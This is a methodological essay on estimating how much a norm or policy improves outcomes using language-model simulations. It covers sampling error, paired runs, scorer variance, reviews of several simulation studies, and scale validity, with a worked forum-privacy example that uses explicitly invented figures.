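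The path is the unit of analysis because transitions on the same path aren't independent. If a name leaks on day 3, privacy is low on every later day, so all those low scores may reflect one event. Treating 100 paths of 30 days as 3,000 independent state scores could make the standard error too small by a factor of up to √30, or about 5.5. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found a similar problem in tests of language models. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if every question were independent.

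With preferences between states, assuming independence can also make the standard error too large, because a fall one day and a recovery the next partly cancel. In the prisoner's dilemma with one constant cooperator and one random player, treating every round as independent makes it about five times too large.

Simulated members read and answer one another's posts, so they aren't independent observations. A path with 3,000 members therefore counts as one observation. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also uses the whole simulation run as the unit of analysis.

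Paths from the same starting day also resemble one another, so for a fixed number of paths, using more starting days gives a smaller standard error. Suppose half of the variance of 0.04 comes from differences between starting days and half from chance during the path. With 100 starting days and one path from each, the standard error is 0.02. With 20 starting days and five paths from each, it is √[(0.02 + 0.02/5)/20], or about 0.035.

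Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to reduce the variation, because this can change the average as well. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions correctly two thirds of the time, and choosing its most likely answer every time raises its accuracy to three quarters. In a simulator, the same setting would remove the rare leaks that the forum most needs to know about.

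### Pairing the paths

A relative alignment needs far fewer paths if each path with the norm has a partner without it that shares the same starting state and chance events. A day with a bitter quarrel then lowers both scores, and most of its effect disappears when we subtract them. For *x* pairs,

SE of the difference = √[(*s*<sub>1</sub>² + *s*<sub>0</sub>² - 2*r* *s*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>0</sub>) / *x*]

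where *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>0</sub> are the standard deviations with and without the norm and *r* is the correlation between partners. Independent paths have an *r* of 0. The evaluator can also compute the difference for each pair and apply the ordinary formula to these differences. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to more than two alternatives.

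The two taxes in the prisoner's dilemma show how much pairing can help. The incremental tax has a higher degree than the proportional one by 0.0026. If each tax gets its own random paths, the difference between two single paths has a standard deviation of 0.0219. The true difference then equals two standard errors when

*x* = (2 × 0.0219 / 0.0026)² ≈ 287

with the division done before rounding. Even with 287 paths per tax, an estimate would exceed two standard errors only about half the time, because it is as likely to fall below the true difference as above it. Raising the chance to 80% takes about 580 paths per tax. The 20,000 paths that Sierra and colleagues used were more than enough.

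Now suppose the random player makes the same choices under both taxes. If this player cooperates in five of the ten rounds, the degrees are -0.0600 and -0.0571. If the player cooperates in eight, they are -0.0273 and -0.0250. The degrees vary a lot from pair to pair, but the difference within a pair stays between 0 and 0.003 and has a standard deviation of only 0.0004. One pair would usually be enough to rank the taxes, and a few more are needed only to measure how much the difference varies.

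A language model makes pairing harder because it chooses words at random, and setting the same seed doesn't keep two conversations alike. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, gave two models the same random noise for each word choice. This reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75% for very similar models and by 40% in a comparison of two models of different sizes, but made essentially no difference for very different models. The method requires access to next-word probabilities and models that share a vocabulary.

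Both of the forum's runs use the same model and therefore the same vocabulary, but the norm changes the prompts. After the first differing word, the noise that produced "Hill" in one run may produce something unrelated in the other. Pairing the decisions that ordinary code makes is more practical. Each decision should have its own random number, labelled with the path, day, member and type of decision. If the runs instead take the next number from a shared list, one extra reply in the first run shifts all the later numbers, and paired decisions no longer get the same number.

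The gain will still be smaller than in the game. If both standard deviations are 0.2 and the correlation is 0.5, 100 pairs give a standard error of 0.020, compared with 0.028 for independent paths. The correlation probably falls as the horizon grows, because the discussions have more time to diverge.

Evaluators should average the differences instead of counting how often one norm beats the other. Pairing leaves the expected difference unchanged, but Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that it can change win rates. In one of their examples, one of three models ranks last with independent samples but first with shared noise.

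### Errors that more paths don't reduce

More paths reduce only the sampling error. A simplified formula for the total error adds the disagreement between scorers:

total SE = √(*s*²/*x* + *v*²/*m*)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the paired differences, *v* is how much the estimated effect varies between scorers, and *m* is the number of scorers. If *s* is 0.2 and *v* is 0.03, the total is 0.036 with 100 pairs and one scorer. Increasing the pairs to 10,000 lowers it only to 0.030, while using four scorers with the original 100 pairs lowers it to 0.025. The evaluator can add similar terms for other choices, such as the wording of the prompt.

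Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows that leaving these terms out can make confidence intervals too narrow. When language models judged pairs of chatbot answers, the usual 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt contained the average over all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time at 2,000 comparisons. Coverage was better in smaller samples because their intervals were wider. In a separate application that judged whether answers were safe, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Disagreement between judges about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%, and the general effect of prompt wording for less than 0.5%.

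Wording can matter far more when it describes the simulated people. Ye and colleagues had pairs of agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and described the same personality either plainly or in more detail. Cooperation between GPT-5.2 agents fell from 98.2% to 23.0%. For DeepSeek-V3.2, no change of format shifted cooperation by more than 7.7 percentage points. When the GPT-5.2 agents played against fixed strategies, their cooperation shifted by only 27 points on average, so testing members one at a time could miss most of the problem. *Bias Cascade* (2026) also found that a simulation's success in reproducing known social effects depended on the model and the wording, but not on the number of agents or the background information they received.

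Such a shift may cancel in the relative alignment, so the evaluator has to repeat both runs with each wording and compare the norm's effects. The same applies to a change of simulator or starting states. Changing the scorer takes less computation, because a second scorer can score the existing paths. The evaluator should also change several of these choices at once in some runs, in case a wording affects only one of the models.

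Language models aren't a random sample of all possible simulators, so reporting the range of their results is more honest than reporting a standard error calculated from two or three models. Messing also recommends leaving out one judge at a time to see whether the result depends on any single judge. The evaluator should choose the settings in advance and report them all. Messing cites a study in which deliberately choosing the model and prompt could reverse the sign of 68% of statistically significant effects.

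Even a narrow range can be wrong if every model has the same bias. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) distinguishes errors that developers can fix by changing the model or prompt from biases that persist across models. If every model writes members who are too considerate, the bias will show up only in comparisons with human data, such as the ratings used for calibration and the forum's past rule changes.

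### Results for the forum

Suppose the forum compares its moderation queue with a rule that has software black out private persons' names. The evaluator draws 100 starting days from the archive and simulates 30 days from each one with the queue, with the blackout rule, and with neither. The table gives invented results for the final-state formula. Effects are relative to having no norm, and the standard errors in parentheses cover only sampling error.

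| Setting | Queue, privacy | Blackout, privacy | Queue minus blackout, privacy | Queue, open discussion | Blackout, open discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator 1, main settings | 0.14 (0.02) | 0.20 (0.02) | -0.06 (0.02) | -0.09 (0.02) | -0.04 (0.01) |
| Members described differently | 0.12 (0.02) | 0.17 (0.02) | -0.05 (0.02) | -0.10 (0.02) | -0.05 (0.01) |
| Second scorer | 0.16 (0.02) | 0.21 (0.02) | -0.05 (0.02) | -0.07 (0.02) | -0.04 (0.01) |
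| Only days with a quarrel | 0.22 (0.03) | 0.27 (0.03) | -0.05 (0.02) | -0.15 (0.03) | -0.06 (0.02) |
| Simulator 2 | 0.13 (0.02) | 0.06 (0.02) | 0.07 (0.02) | -0.08 (0.02) | -0.05 (0.01) |

The queue improves privacy and harms open discussion in every row. Its effect on privacy can fairly be stated as 0.14, with a sampling error of 0.02 and a range of 0.12 to 0.16 across simulators, wordings and scorers. The range excludes the 0.22 because that figure measures something different. It suggests that the queue does more for privacy during quarrels, when it also delays more of the discussion.

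An average can hide cases where a norm does harm, so Goyal and colleagues recommend looking at how the effect varies between discussions. Suppose the queue lowers privacy in 22 of the 100 pairs from the first row. If most of these resemble the dispute about Mr Hill, the forum has good reason to test an exemption for posts like his sister's.

The second simulator reverses the ranking of the two norms on privacy. Under each simulator, the difference between the norms is at least three standard errors from zero, so chance variation among the paths is unlikely to explain the reversal, and running more paths wouldn't resolve it. Averaging the two simulators would give a difference of about 0, which neither simulator's results support.

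The stored paths show why the two simulators disagree. When the software blacks out a name, members in the first simulator usually don't try to identify the person another way. In the second, they often write "the nurse with the red door" instead, and everyone knows who she is. The photo rule can't show which simulator is right, because it tested how members respond to a delay, and the blackout rule doesn't delay anything. But the moderator has sometimes removed names from posts, and the archive contains the replies. Counting how many of those replies hinted at the person's identity would help settle the ranking more than simulating another thousand months.

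## Studies that score rules by simulated consequences

Several research groups have scored rules by simulating what happens under them, though none carried out every step of the forum example. Some had a language model rewrite a story as if a policy had been in force. Others placed language-model agents in a simulation governed by a rule and measured how well the agents did.

### Rewriting a story under a policy

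Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, tested Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which sets transparency duties for certain AI systems. GPT-4 wrote short stories set in the United States in 2029, each showing one harm that generative AI might cause through the news. It then received the text of Article 50 and rewrote each story as if the law were in force. 234 people rated 117 pairs of stories on scales from 1 to 5. The average rating for severity fell by 0.38 from 3.66, and the average for magnitude, the number of people affected, fell by 0.23 from 3.79.

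Chance differences between the stories can't explain the overall fall in severity. The changes had a standard deviation of 1.01. Even if everyone who read a pair had given identical ratings, which would leave only 117 independent observations, the standard error would be about 0.09. Results for single themes are less reliable. The largest fall in severity, 0.89 for legal rights, comes from three stories that are all about copyright. Ratings for education, security and social cohesion did not change significantly.

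In one story, a reader called Mary is trapped in partisan news. In the rewritten version, a label identifies an article as AI-generated, so she questions it and looks for human-written articles with opposing arguments. Raters lowered the severity rating by 2 points. But the improvement depends on Mary noticing the label and acting on it, and GPT-4 wrote the story so that she does. A real reader might ignore the label, and a single rewritten version can't show how likely that is.

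*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) replaces human raters with a language model, because human raters are too slow and expensive for comparing thousands of policies. The researchers studied political manipulation, unemployment and media sensationalism, using three of the 2024 stories for each harm, with an average length of 342 words. Members of the public had suggested the policy options, such as requiring news publishers to disclose any use of AI. The 31 options for political manipulation can be combined in 2<sup>31</sup> ways, a little over two billion. The researchers ruled out options they considered illegal or technically impossible, which left 22 options and about 4.2 million combinations.

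A genetic algorithm, the method Montes and Sierra used for their tax society, searched these combinations for the highest value of

*F* = *αM* - *βC* + *γD*

where *M* is the reduction in harm, *C* the cost as judged by the researchers, and *D* the public's support for the chosen options. The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* are up to the user. Only *M* comes from the simulation. For each story, it is 0.65 times the fall in severity plus 0.35 times the fall in magnitude, averaged over the three stories.

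*M* measures relative alignment over a single step, where the original story is the run without the norm and the rewritten story is the run with it. Let *h* be 0.65 × severity + 0.35 × magnitude for one story, and let the story's value score be (3 - *h*)/2, so that the least harmful story scores 1 and the most harmful scores -1. Subtracting the original story's score from the rewritten story's gives half the fall in *h*, so the relative alignment of a policy is *M*/2. There is only one step because the model replaces the whole story at once instead of working out what each character would do next.

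The table applies this conversion to the best combinations that the search found under four sets of weights, averaged over the three harms.

| What the search took into account | Options chosen | Fall in severity | Fall in magnitude | Relative alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, cost and public support equally | 1 | 1.28 | 1.08 | 0.61 |
| Mostly harm, with some cost and support | 5 | 1.58 | 1.43 | 0.76 |
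| Harm and cost equally | 3 | 1.67 | 1.49 | 0.80 |
| Harm only | 11 | 1.76 | 1.60 | 0.85 |

Barnett and colleagues conclude that the weights strongly affect which policies look best. When cost had no weight, two thirds of the runs selected at least one option that the researchers had ruled out, such as making it illegal to use AI to misrepresent the facts. Runs with the same weights also often ended with different combinations, which the researchers see as a useful range of starting points for deliberation.

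In the last column, one option achieves about 70% of the harm reduction that eleven achieve. The search may have found a single very effective measure, with the others adding little. Another possibility is that almost any rewriting lowers the score, since the original stories were written to show a harm and the new version has to include a law. Rewriting the stories under an irrelevant law, such as one on the paper size of newspapers, would help distinguish these explanations.

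One of the published examples shows how rewriting alone could lower the score. In the original, a labourer called John reads that drinking pesticide helps with weight loss and considers trying it. In the version rewritten under eight policy options, the headline still appears and still appeals to people like John, but the story no longer mentions his temptation and doesn't explain what changed his mind. A scorer could easily mistake this omission for an effect of the policy.

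### How far to trust the scorer

The scorer is o3-mini, an OpenAI model, prompted to play five judges, including a worried parent and a professor of communication. Barnett and colleagues chose the prompt and mix of judges whose scores best matched human ratings. They then tested the scorer on 18 stories that 109 people had rated. Its scores correlated with the average human rating at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for magnitude and 0.62 for plausibility.

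With only 18 stories, the 95% interval for the severity correlation runs from about 0.52 to 0.92. The correlation also compares ratings of single stories, whereas *M* depends on the change from one version to the other. A scorer could correctly rank a false political scandal above a dull newspaper and still misjudge how much a label helps. The correlation also would not reveal it if all the model's changes were twice as large as people's. The 2024 human raters lowered their severity ratings of the political stories by 0.56 on average, less than half the smallest fall in the table, but that comparison is rough because the policies were different and the search kept only the best ones.

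Keeping the best combinations also biases their scores upward, because each score comes from three rewritten stories and so depends partly on luck. If 200 combinations were equally good and each score had a standard error of 0.2, the highest score would exceed the true value by about 0.55 on average. Rewriting the stories many more times under the winning combination and reporting only the new scores would remove this bias.

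The same model, o3-mini, rewrites the stories and scores them. Barnett and colleagues argue that if o3-mini scores its own writing too highly, it does so for every policy, so the ranking stays the same. They also had two Claude models score stories. These gave lower scores throughout, but the changes in score between versions did not differ significantly from o3-mini's. This suggests that the choice of scorer has little effect on the measured changes, but using another scorer can't correct a story in which the policy works better than it would in reality. The rewritten texts also often mention the new legislation, so no scorer can be kept blind to which version it is reading.

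Barnett and colleagues say they measure perceived rather than actual harm reduction. They present the method as a way to decide which policies deserve a proper evaluation. That use seems right, and the method is cheap, at $60 to $180 for one harm and one set of weights.

### Projecting consequences over several steps

In the rewritten stories, the language model decides in one go how everything turns out. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, instead follow the consequences step by step. Their subject is the advice that a language model gives, but the procedure would work equally well with a norm as its starting point:

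1. Start from a user's question and the model's answer.
2. Ask a language model which events could follow if the user acted on the answer, then which events could follow those, and so on. One event may have several causes.
3. Label each event for likelihood (low, medium or high), severity (also low, medium or high) and timing (days, months or years).
4. Stop at a set depth, or when all the newest events are unlikely.
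5. Take the most likely and severe events, and name the groups of people they would affect.
6. Ask how each group would be affected, and give the replies to the original model so that it can improve its answer.

Sun and colleagues also trained a model on the improved answers, so that it would give safer advice without running the projection each time.

To test whether projection helps detect hidden dangers, the researchers built a set of 100 questions about areas such as school, work and relationships. The questions look harmless but could lead to harm if the user followed the advice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them and people checked them. With projection, accuracy at recognizing the harmful questions rose by more than 20%. However, the people who labelled the questions first read possible long-term consequences generated by a language model, so the labels may favour a method that also generates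 consequences before deciding.

Sun and colleagues also compared their improved answers with those of other methods on three existing safety tests, using GPT-4o as the judge. One of those methods was multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticize one another's answers.

| Model that answers | Safety test | Projection better | Tie | Debate better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | AdvBench | 92% | 6% | 2% |
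| Vicuna 13B | SafeRLHF | 76% | 10% | 14% |
| Vicuna 13B | WildGuardMix | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| GPT-4o-mini | AdvBench | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | SafeRLHF | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildGuardMix | 50% | 11% | 39% |

GPT-4o-mini projected the consequences in every case. Vicuna, a weaker model in a version without safety training, therefore had help from a stronger model, which may explain some of its gains. The gains for GPT-4o-mini itself are better evidence. But a model can give a safer answer without predicting anything correctly. AdvBench consists of openly harmful requests, and any reminder that crime has victims might make a model refuse them.

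There is little evidence on how accurate the predictions are. Sun and colleagues sorted the errors they noticed in the projected events, and 71.6% were causal, meaning that an event didn't follow from the one before. This is a share of the errors, so it doesn't measure how often the projections go wrong. The only comparison with real events is for the Volkswagen emissions scandal. They described the plan to detect emissions tests and change the engine's behaviour, leaving out names and dates, and the projection included an official investigation and a public outcry. The scandal is so famous that its outcome was probably already in the model's training data.

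The projection also can't be turned into an alignment degree as it stands, because its likelihoods are labels instead of probabilities. Suppose the forum's norm leads to long delays, the delays drive members to a private chat, and a false rumour spreads there, with each event rated "high" given the one before. The rumour's probability is 0.34 if "high" means 0.7, and 0.73 if it means 0.9. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model the uncertainty of the transitions. And because the search looks for serious harms, an average over the events it finds would make any norm look bad. Their method is better suited to identifying which harms the forum's simulation should be able to represent.

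### Agents under a written constitution

The work closest to the formulas for the alignment degree concerns constitutions for groups of AI agents. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, look for the constitution with the highest expected score over the paths it leads to. A constitution here is a short list of rules in plain English, placed in every agent's prompt. Each path receives the score

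*S* = max(0, 0.5*P* + 0.3*V* - 0.2*C*)

where *P* is the share of the group's projects that get done, *V* the share of agents who survive, and *C* the frequency of attacks and thefts. Averaging *S* over sampled paths is the same calculation as for the final-state alignment degree, except that the score depends on the whole path and can't be negative.

Kumar and colleagues compared four constitutions in a simulation with six agents, all based on the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The agents move around a small grid for 40 turns, collecting materials for two building projects. Every ten turns, an overseer removes the agent that has contributed least. One constitution is aggressive, one asks agents to be helpful, harmless and honest, one was written by Claude Opus 4.5, and one was found by an evolutionary search. Each constitution's score is an average over ten simulated paths.

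| Constitution | Projects done | Survivors | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The evolved constitution requires agents to deposit materials immediately and to send messages only in special cases. Agents spent only 1% of their actions on communication under these rules, compared with 62% under the "helpful, harmless, honest" rules. This is convincing evidence that designers can use a simulation to find a rule they would probably not have thought of.

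But the "societal stability" score measures less than its name suggests. The overseer always removes four of the six agents, so survival can't exceed 33%, and every constitution except the aggressive one reached that limit. The evolved constitution's whole lead over the "helpful, harmless, honest" one comes from productivity. Kumar and colleagues tried 27 sets of weights, and the evolved constitution always came first, followed by the "helpful, harmless, honest" one and then the aggressive one. This order was guaranteed because each constitution does at least as well as the next on all three components. Scores are also cut off at 0, so the aggressive constitution, which would otherwise have averaged about -0.07, can't be distinguished from an even worse one.

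The search scored each candidate on only two paths, so the winner's score probably included some luck. A rerun of the winner over ten paths gave a slightly lower score, 0.556 compared with 0.577 in the search.

### The same rules under different incentives

Kumar and colleagues ran every simulation with a constitution, so their scores don't show how much any constitution helps compared with having none. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) adds a run without one. It also tests constitutions that the agents wrote themselves by proposing amendments and voting on them. In its public goods game, six agents each decide how many of their ten tokens to put into a pool. The game multiplies the pool by a fixed number and divides the result equally among them. Contributing makes the group richer when the multiplier is 1.5 and poorer when it is 0.75.

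The evolutionary search used a multiplier of 1.5 and produced rules that require agents to contribute all ten tokens and to pay to punish anyone who doesn't. Niranjani and colleagues then kept these rules and changed the multiplier, running each case ten times. The last column shows the score with the evolved constitution minus the score without a constitution.

| Multiplier | No constitution | Agents' own rules | Evolved rules | Relative alignment of evolved rules |
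|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 | 0.138 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 | 0.053 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 | -0.036 |

Across the rows, the evolved rules go from clearly better than the no-rules baseline to worse than it, but their own score barely changes, so that score alone doesn't show the decline. The agents' own rules beat the baseline in every row, probably because the agents knew the multiplier when they wrote them. Agents made their own rules in 30 runs across this game and two others, and they never proposed punishment.

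Niranjani and colleagues' explanation for the rising baseline needs checking before anyone builds on this result. They say the baseline rises because agents contribute less when contributions destroy value. But they describe productivity in this game as use of the pool and harm as free-riding, which implies that contributing less should lower the score. The way they rescale productivity for each multiplier may explain the discrepancy.

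If the rules are meant for AI agents, these experiments have an advantage over the forum. The simulated agents don't need to resemble people, because they can be the same models the rules will later govern. The environment still has to resemble the one the agents will work in, and the multiplier shows how much the results can depend on a single number in the environment.

### Taxes and shared resources

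*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated a hundred workers, all played by the small model Llama 3.1 8B, with occupations, opinions and earning power that follow American census data. Each worker repeatedly chose how many hours to work. A planner agent set income tax rates for seven brackets, and the revenue went back to the workers in equal shares. Code collected the tax, so the workers couldn't evade it as some agents do in Montes and Sierra's tax society.

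The score is social welfare, the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by the worker's income before tax so that poorer workers count for more. The planner's tax rates raised social welfare by 93% compared with actual US rates. Rates found by a systematic search around the planner's solution raised it by 114%.

The simulated workers in the experiment kept adjusting their hours for about 120 steps after a tax change. With tax years of 8 steps, the planner reached 62% of the best achievable welfare, compared with 90% for tax years of 128 steps. Doubling the year to 256 steps brought no further gain. Plotting when behaviour settles, as Karten and colleagues did, is a good way to choose a horizon when there are no real data on the speed of adaptation.

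The 93% is hard to interpret, however, because utility has no natural zero. If welfare rises from 100 to 193, the gain is 93%, but moving the zero point to lower both totals by 50 makes the same gain 186%. Part of the utility also depends on whether a language model judges the worker satisfied with the tax system. One entrepreneur was satisfied because the tax let them keep 68% of the next dollar, above a target of 65%. A dissatisfied worker could lose half their utility, so the planner may have gained a lot by moving rates past such targets.

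The simulated workers' incomes closely match the census data, but this validates only the starting state. Karten and colleagues did not test whether the workers change their hours after a tax reform as real workers do, although economists have studied many such reforms. The workers' skills also never change, so a tax can't affect anyone's decision to train for a better job.

Other researchers have studied rules for shared resources. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced *GovSim*, a simulation in which agents live off a common stock that they can exhaust. Agents running on the best model tested at the time avoided exhausting the stock in fewer than 54% of runs. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes one remedy, a prompt sentence warning that the stock will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a stated amount. The warning doesn't forbid anything, so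 any improvement it brings comes from information rather than a norm. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies self-government in the same simulation.

### Can agents carry out the evaluation?

In all these studies, researchers designed the simulation themselves. *PolicySimEval* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language-model agents can do that work. The benchmark has 20 complete policy problems with expert solutions, 65 smaller tasks such as calibrating the behaviour of simulated people, and 200 automatically generated tasks. The best agent, GPT-4o with web search, reached a "coverage rate" of 24.5% on the complete problems.

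The coverage rate measures how many words and phrases the agent's text shares with the expert's, so this figure doesn't mean that the agent predicted a quarter of the policies' effects correctly. A correct analysis in different words would score badly. The same agent completed 23.7% of the required steps, which is a more informative measure. Kang and colleagues also measured how close the agents' outcomes came to ideal ones, but an ideal outcome isn't necessarily what a policy would bring about.

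Some of the other results are hard to use because it is unclear whether higher scores are better. Kang and colleagues define one measure as the error in simulated behaviour and another as the average time per task, yet they treat higher numbers as better for both. The two models they tested, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, date from 2024, so the low scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

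### How the designs compare

The table leaves out *PolicySimEval*, which tests evaluators rather than rules, and the resource simulations, which mostly test whether agents cooperate at all. In the study by Sun and colleagues, the model's advice takes the place of the norm.

| Study | State | How the norm enters | Horizon | Scorer | Check against reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues, 2024 | A short story | GPT-4 rewrites the story under the law | One step | 234 people | People rated plausibility; no comparison with real effects |
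| Barnett and colleagues, 2026 | A story of about 342 words | o3-mini rewrites the story under a set of policies | One step | o3-mini, with a prompt tuned to human ratings | Human ratings of 18 stories; no comparison with real effects |
| Sun and colleagues | Short descriptions of events | The advice is the starting point of the projection | Several steps, covering days to years | The projecting model labels severity; GPT-4o compares the final answers | One well-known past case |
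| Kumar and colleagues | Positions, materials and messages on a grid | Rules in the agents' prompts | 40 turns | A formula for productivity, survival and conflict | None outside the game |
| Niranjani and colleagues | Game variables and messages | Rules in the agents' prompts, evolved or voted in | 40 or 80 turns | The same formula, adapted to each game | None outside the games |
| Karten and colleagues | Incomes, hours, tax rates and a text history | Code collects the tax | Tax years of 128 steps | A welfare formula, partly dependent on a model's judgement of satisfaction | Starting incomes match census data; responses to taxes untested |

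## What the number can and cannot mean

The forum's evaluator estimated that the moderation queue improves privacy by 0.14. Whether this figure is valid depends on what someone wants to conclude from it, because an alignment degree can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Shepard (2016) quotes the American professional standards for educational and psychological testing, which define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use.

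### From a ranking to a comparable figure

The table lists four claims, from weakest to strongest. Each claim requires the evidence in its own row and in the rows above it.

| Claim | Example from the forum | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One norm beats another in one simulator | The blackout rule does more for privacy than the queue in simulator 1 | Matched runs, a small sampling error and a score that people can meaningfully average |
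| The ranking holds across simulators | The queue does more for privacy than no norm in both simulators | The same order with other simulators, wordings and scorers |
| The effect has a certain size | The queue raises privacy by 0.14 | Past rule changes whose real effects match the simulated ones in size |
| The figure is comparable across settings or values | The queue's gain of 0.14 in privacy outweighs its loss of 0.09 in open discussion | A common unit for the two scores |

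The forum can't make the second claim about the blackout rule and the queue, because simulator 2 reverses their order. It can make that claim about the queue and having no norm, but the claim is only about simulators, which may share a bias.

A simulator can also rank effects correctly but get their sizes wrong, as GPT-4 did when it predicted the results of survey experiments. The ranking is enough to choose between two norms that take the same effort. To decide whether the queue is worth a volunteer's evenings, members need to know the size of its effect in a unit they understand. If the privacy score comes from counting exposures, with 20,000 a month as the worst case, then 0.14 means 1,400 fewer exposures a month.

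### Why an average needs more than an order

Suppose everybody agrees that privacy on the forum can end up bad, middling or good, in that order. The evaluator gives the bad state 0 and the good state 1. Norm A always leads to the middling state. Norm B is a pledge never to name anyone. Members are equally likely to keep it, which leads to the good state, or break it, which leads to the bad state, so norm B's average score is 0.5. Norm B ranks higher if the middling state scores 0.4, but norm A ranks higher if it scores 0.6. Both scores are consistent with the agreed order of the states, so that order doesn't settle which norm ranks higher.

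An ordinal scale fixes only the order of the states. Averaging requires an interval scale, which also fixes the relative sizes of the differences between them, as Celsius does for temperature. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, never changes which norm has the higher average, but stretching one part of the scale can.

Although the exposure formula is based on a count, it still assumes that going from 0 to 1,000 exposures harms privacy as much as going from 10,000 to 11,000. Someone could reasonably object that the first readers of a secret do most of the damage.

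Decision theorists set the middle score by asking about gambles. If members think the middling state is as good as a 70% chance of the good state and a 30% chance of the bad one, the middling state scores 0.7. This score reflects their attitude to risk, which is appropriate here because the norms have uncertain results. However, people often answer such questions inconsistently.

Some rankings hold whatever score the middling state gets. Suppose the queue leads to the good state on 50% of paths and the middling state on 40%, while having no norm leads to the good state on 30% and the middling state on 40%. The queue's average score is then 0.2 higher for any middling score. The evaluator can use the stored paths to check whether a ranking depends on that score before worrying about how to set it.

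Economists have argued about the same problem in research on happiness, where people choose between answers such as "very happy" and "pretty happy". *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) showed that researchers can almost never tell from such answers which of two groups is happier on average, unless they make strong assumptions. In reply, Kaiser and Vendrik argued in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research* that a typical result would reverse only if people used the scale very unevenly, and that people seem to use it fairly evenly.

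*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) reanalysed more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 papers. In wellbeing research, about 60% of results changed sign under some spacing of the answers, but only about 25% did so under a spacing that the paper's experiments made plausible. The relative sizes of effects were much less robust than their signs. For example, the estimated income needed to make up for unemployment varied a great deal. This suggests that uneven scoring makes claims about the size of a norm's effect less reliable than claims about its direction.

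Kaiser and Lepinteur measure unevenness as the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring scores, divided by its largest possible value. If the middle score is 0.4, the gaps are 0.4 and 0.6, and the unevenness is 0.1/0.5, or 20%. If members keep the pledge only 40% of the time, norm A leads norm B by 0.5 to 0.4 with even spacing, and B overtakes A only if the unevenness exceeds 20%. An evaluator could report this threshold next to the ranking. It is less certain how much unevenness is plausible when a language model does the scoring, because Kaiser and Lepinteur's experiments tested people.

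### Comparing values and people

Montes and Sierra keep all value scores between -1 and 1 to make values easier to compare, but a common range doesn't give the scores a common unit. The queue's gain of 0.14 in privacy and loss of 0.09 in open discussion add up to 0.05. If the evaluator had chosen 40,000 exposures as the worst case instead of 20,000, the gain in privacy would be 0.07 and the total -0.02, so the queue would be rated harmful instead of beneficial even though nothing on the forum had changed.

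Weights can correct for the choice of worst case, but somebody has to choose them. Members will probably find weights harder to choose than the number of exposures they would accept to get an urgent warning published a day sooner. Comparing two forums raises the same difficulty, since 20,000 exposures would be a disaster for a forum with 300 members but might be an ordinary month for one with 30,000.

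Montes and Sierra multiply the scores for equality and fairness, which makes the result depend on where zero lies. If one set of norms scores 0.9 for equality and 0.2 for fairness, and another scores 0.5 and 0.4, the products are 0.18 and 0.20, so the second set ranks higher. These scores are on a scale from -1 to 1. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, they become 0.95 and 0.60 for the first set and 0.75 and 0.70 for the second. The products are then 0.57 and 0.525, so the first set ranks higher.

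Averaging over people requires a common unit too. Suppose the queue raises Mr Hill's rating of the forum by 0.8 and lowers the ratings of ten impatient members by 0.1 each. The average change is slightly negative. But if those ten exaggerate, so that a loss of 0.1 on their scale equals 0.05 on his, the average is slightly positive. Relative alignment cancels a member's habit of rating everything too high, but not a habit of spreading ratings twice as widely as everyone else.

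Rescaling everyone's ratings to the same range would give all members an equal say, which is defensible for a vote, but it doesn't show how strongly each person feels. A more informative report would give separate results for the people named in posts, the people who write them and the people who read them. If a norm benefits all three groups, nobody has to weigh one group's gains against another's losses.

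### Whether the score measures the value

A perfectly even scale may still measure the wrong thing. Social scientists say an instrument has construct validity if it captures the concept it is meant to measure. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four levels of measurement. For the forum, the first is the broad idea of privacy, with all its meanings. The second is an explicit definition, such as "personal information doesn't spread without consent". The third is the instrument, which here includes the simulator, the scorer and the formula. The fourth is the measurement, 0.14.

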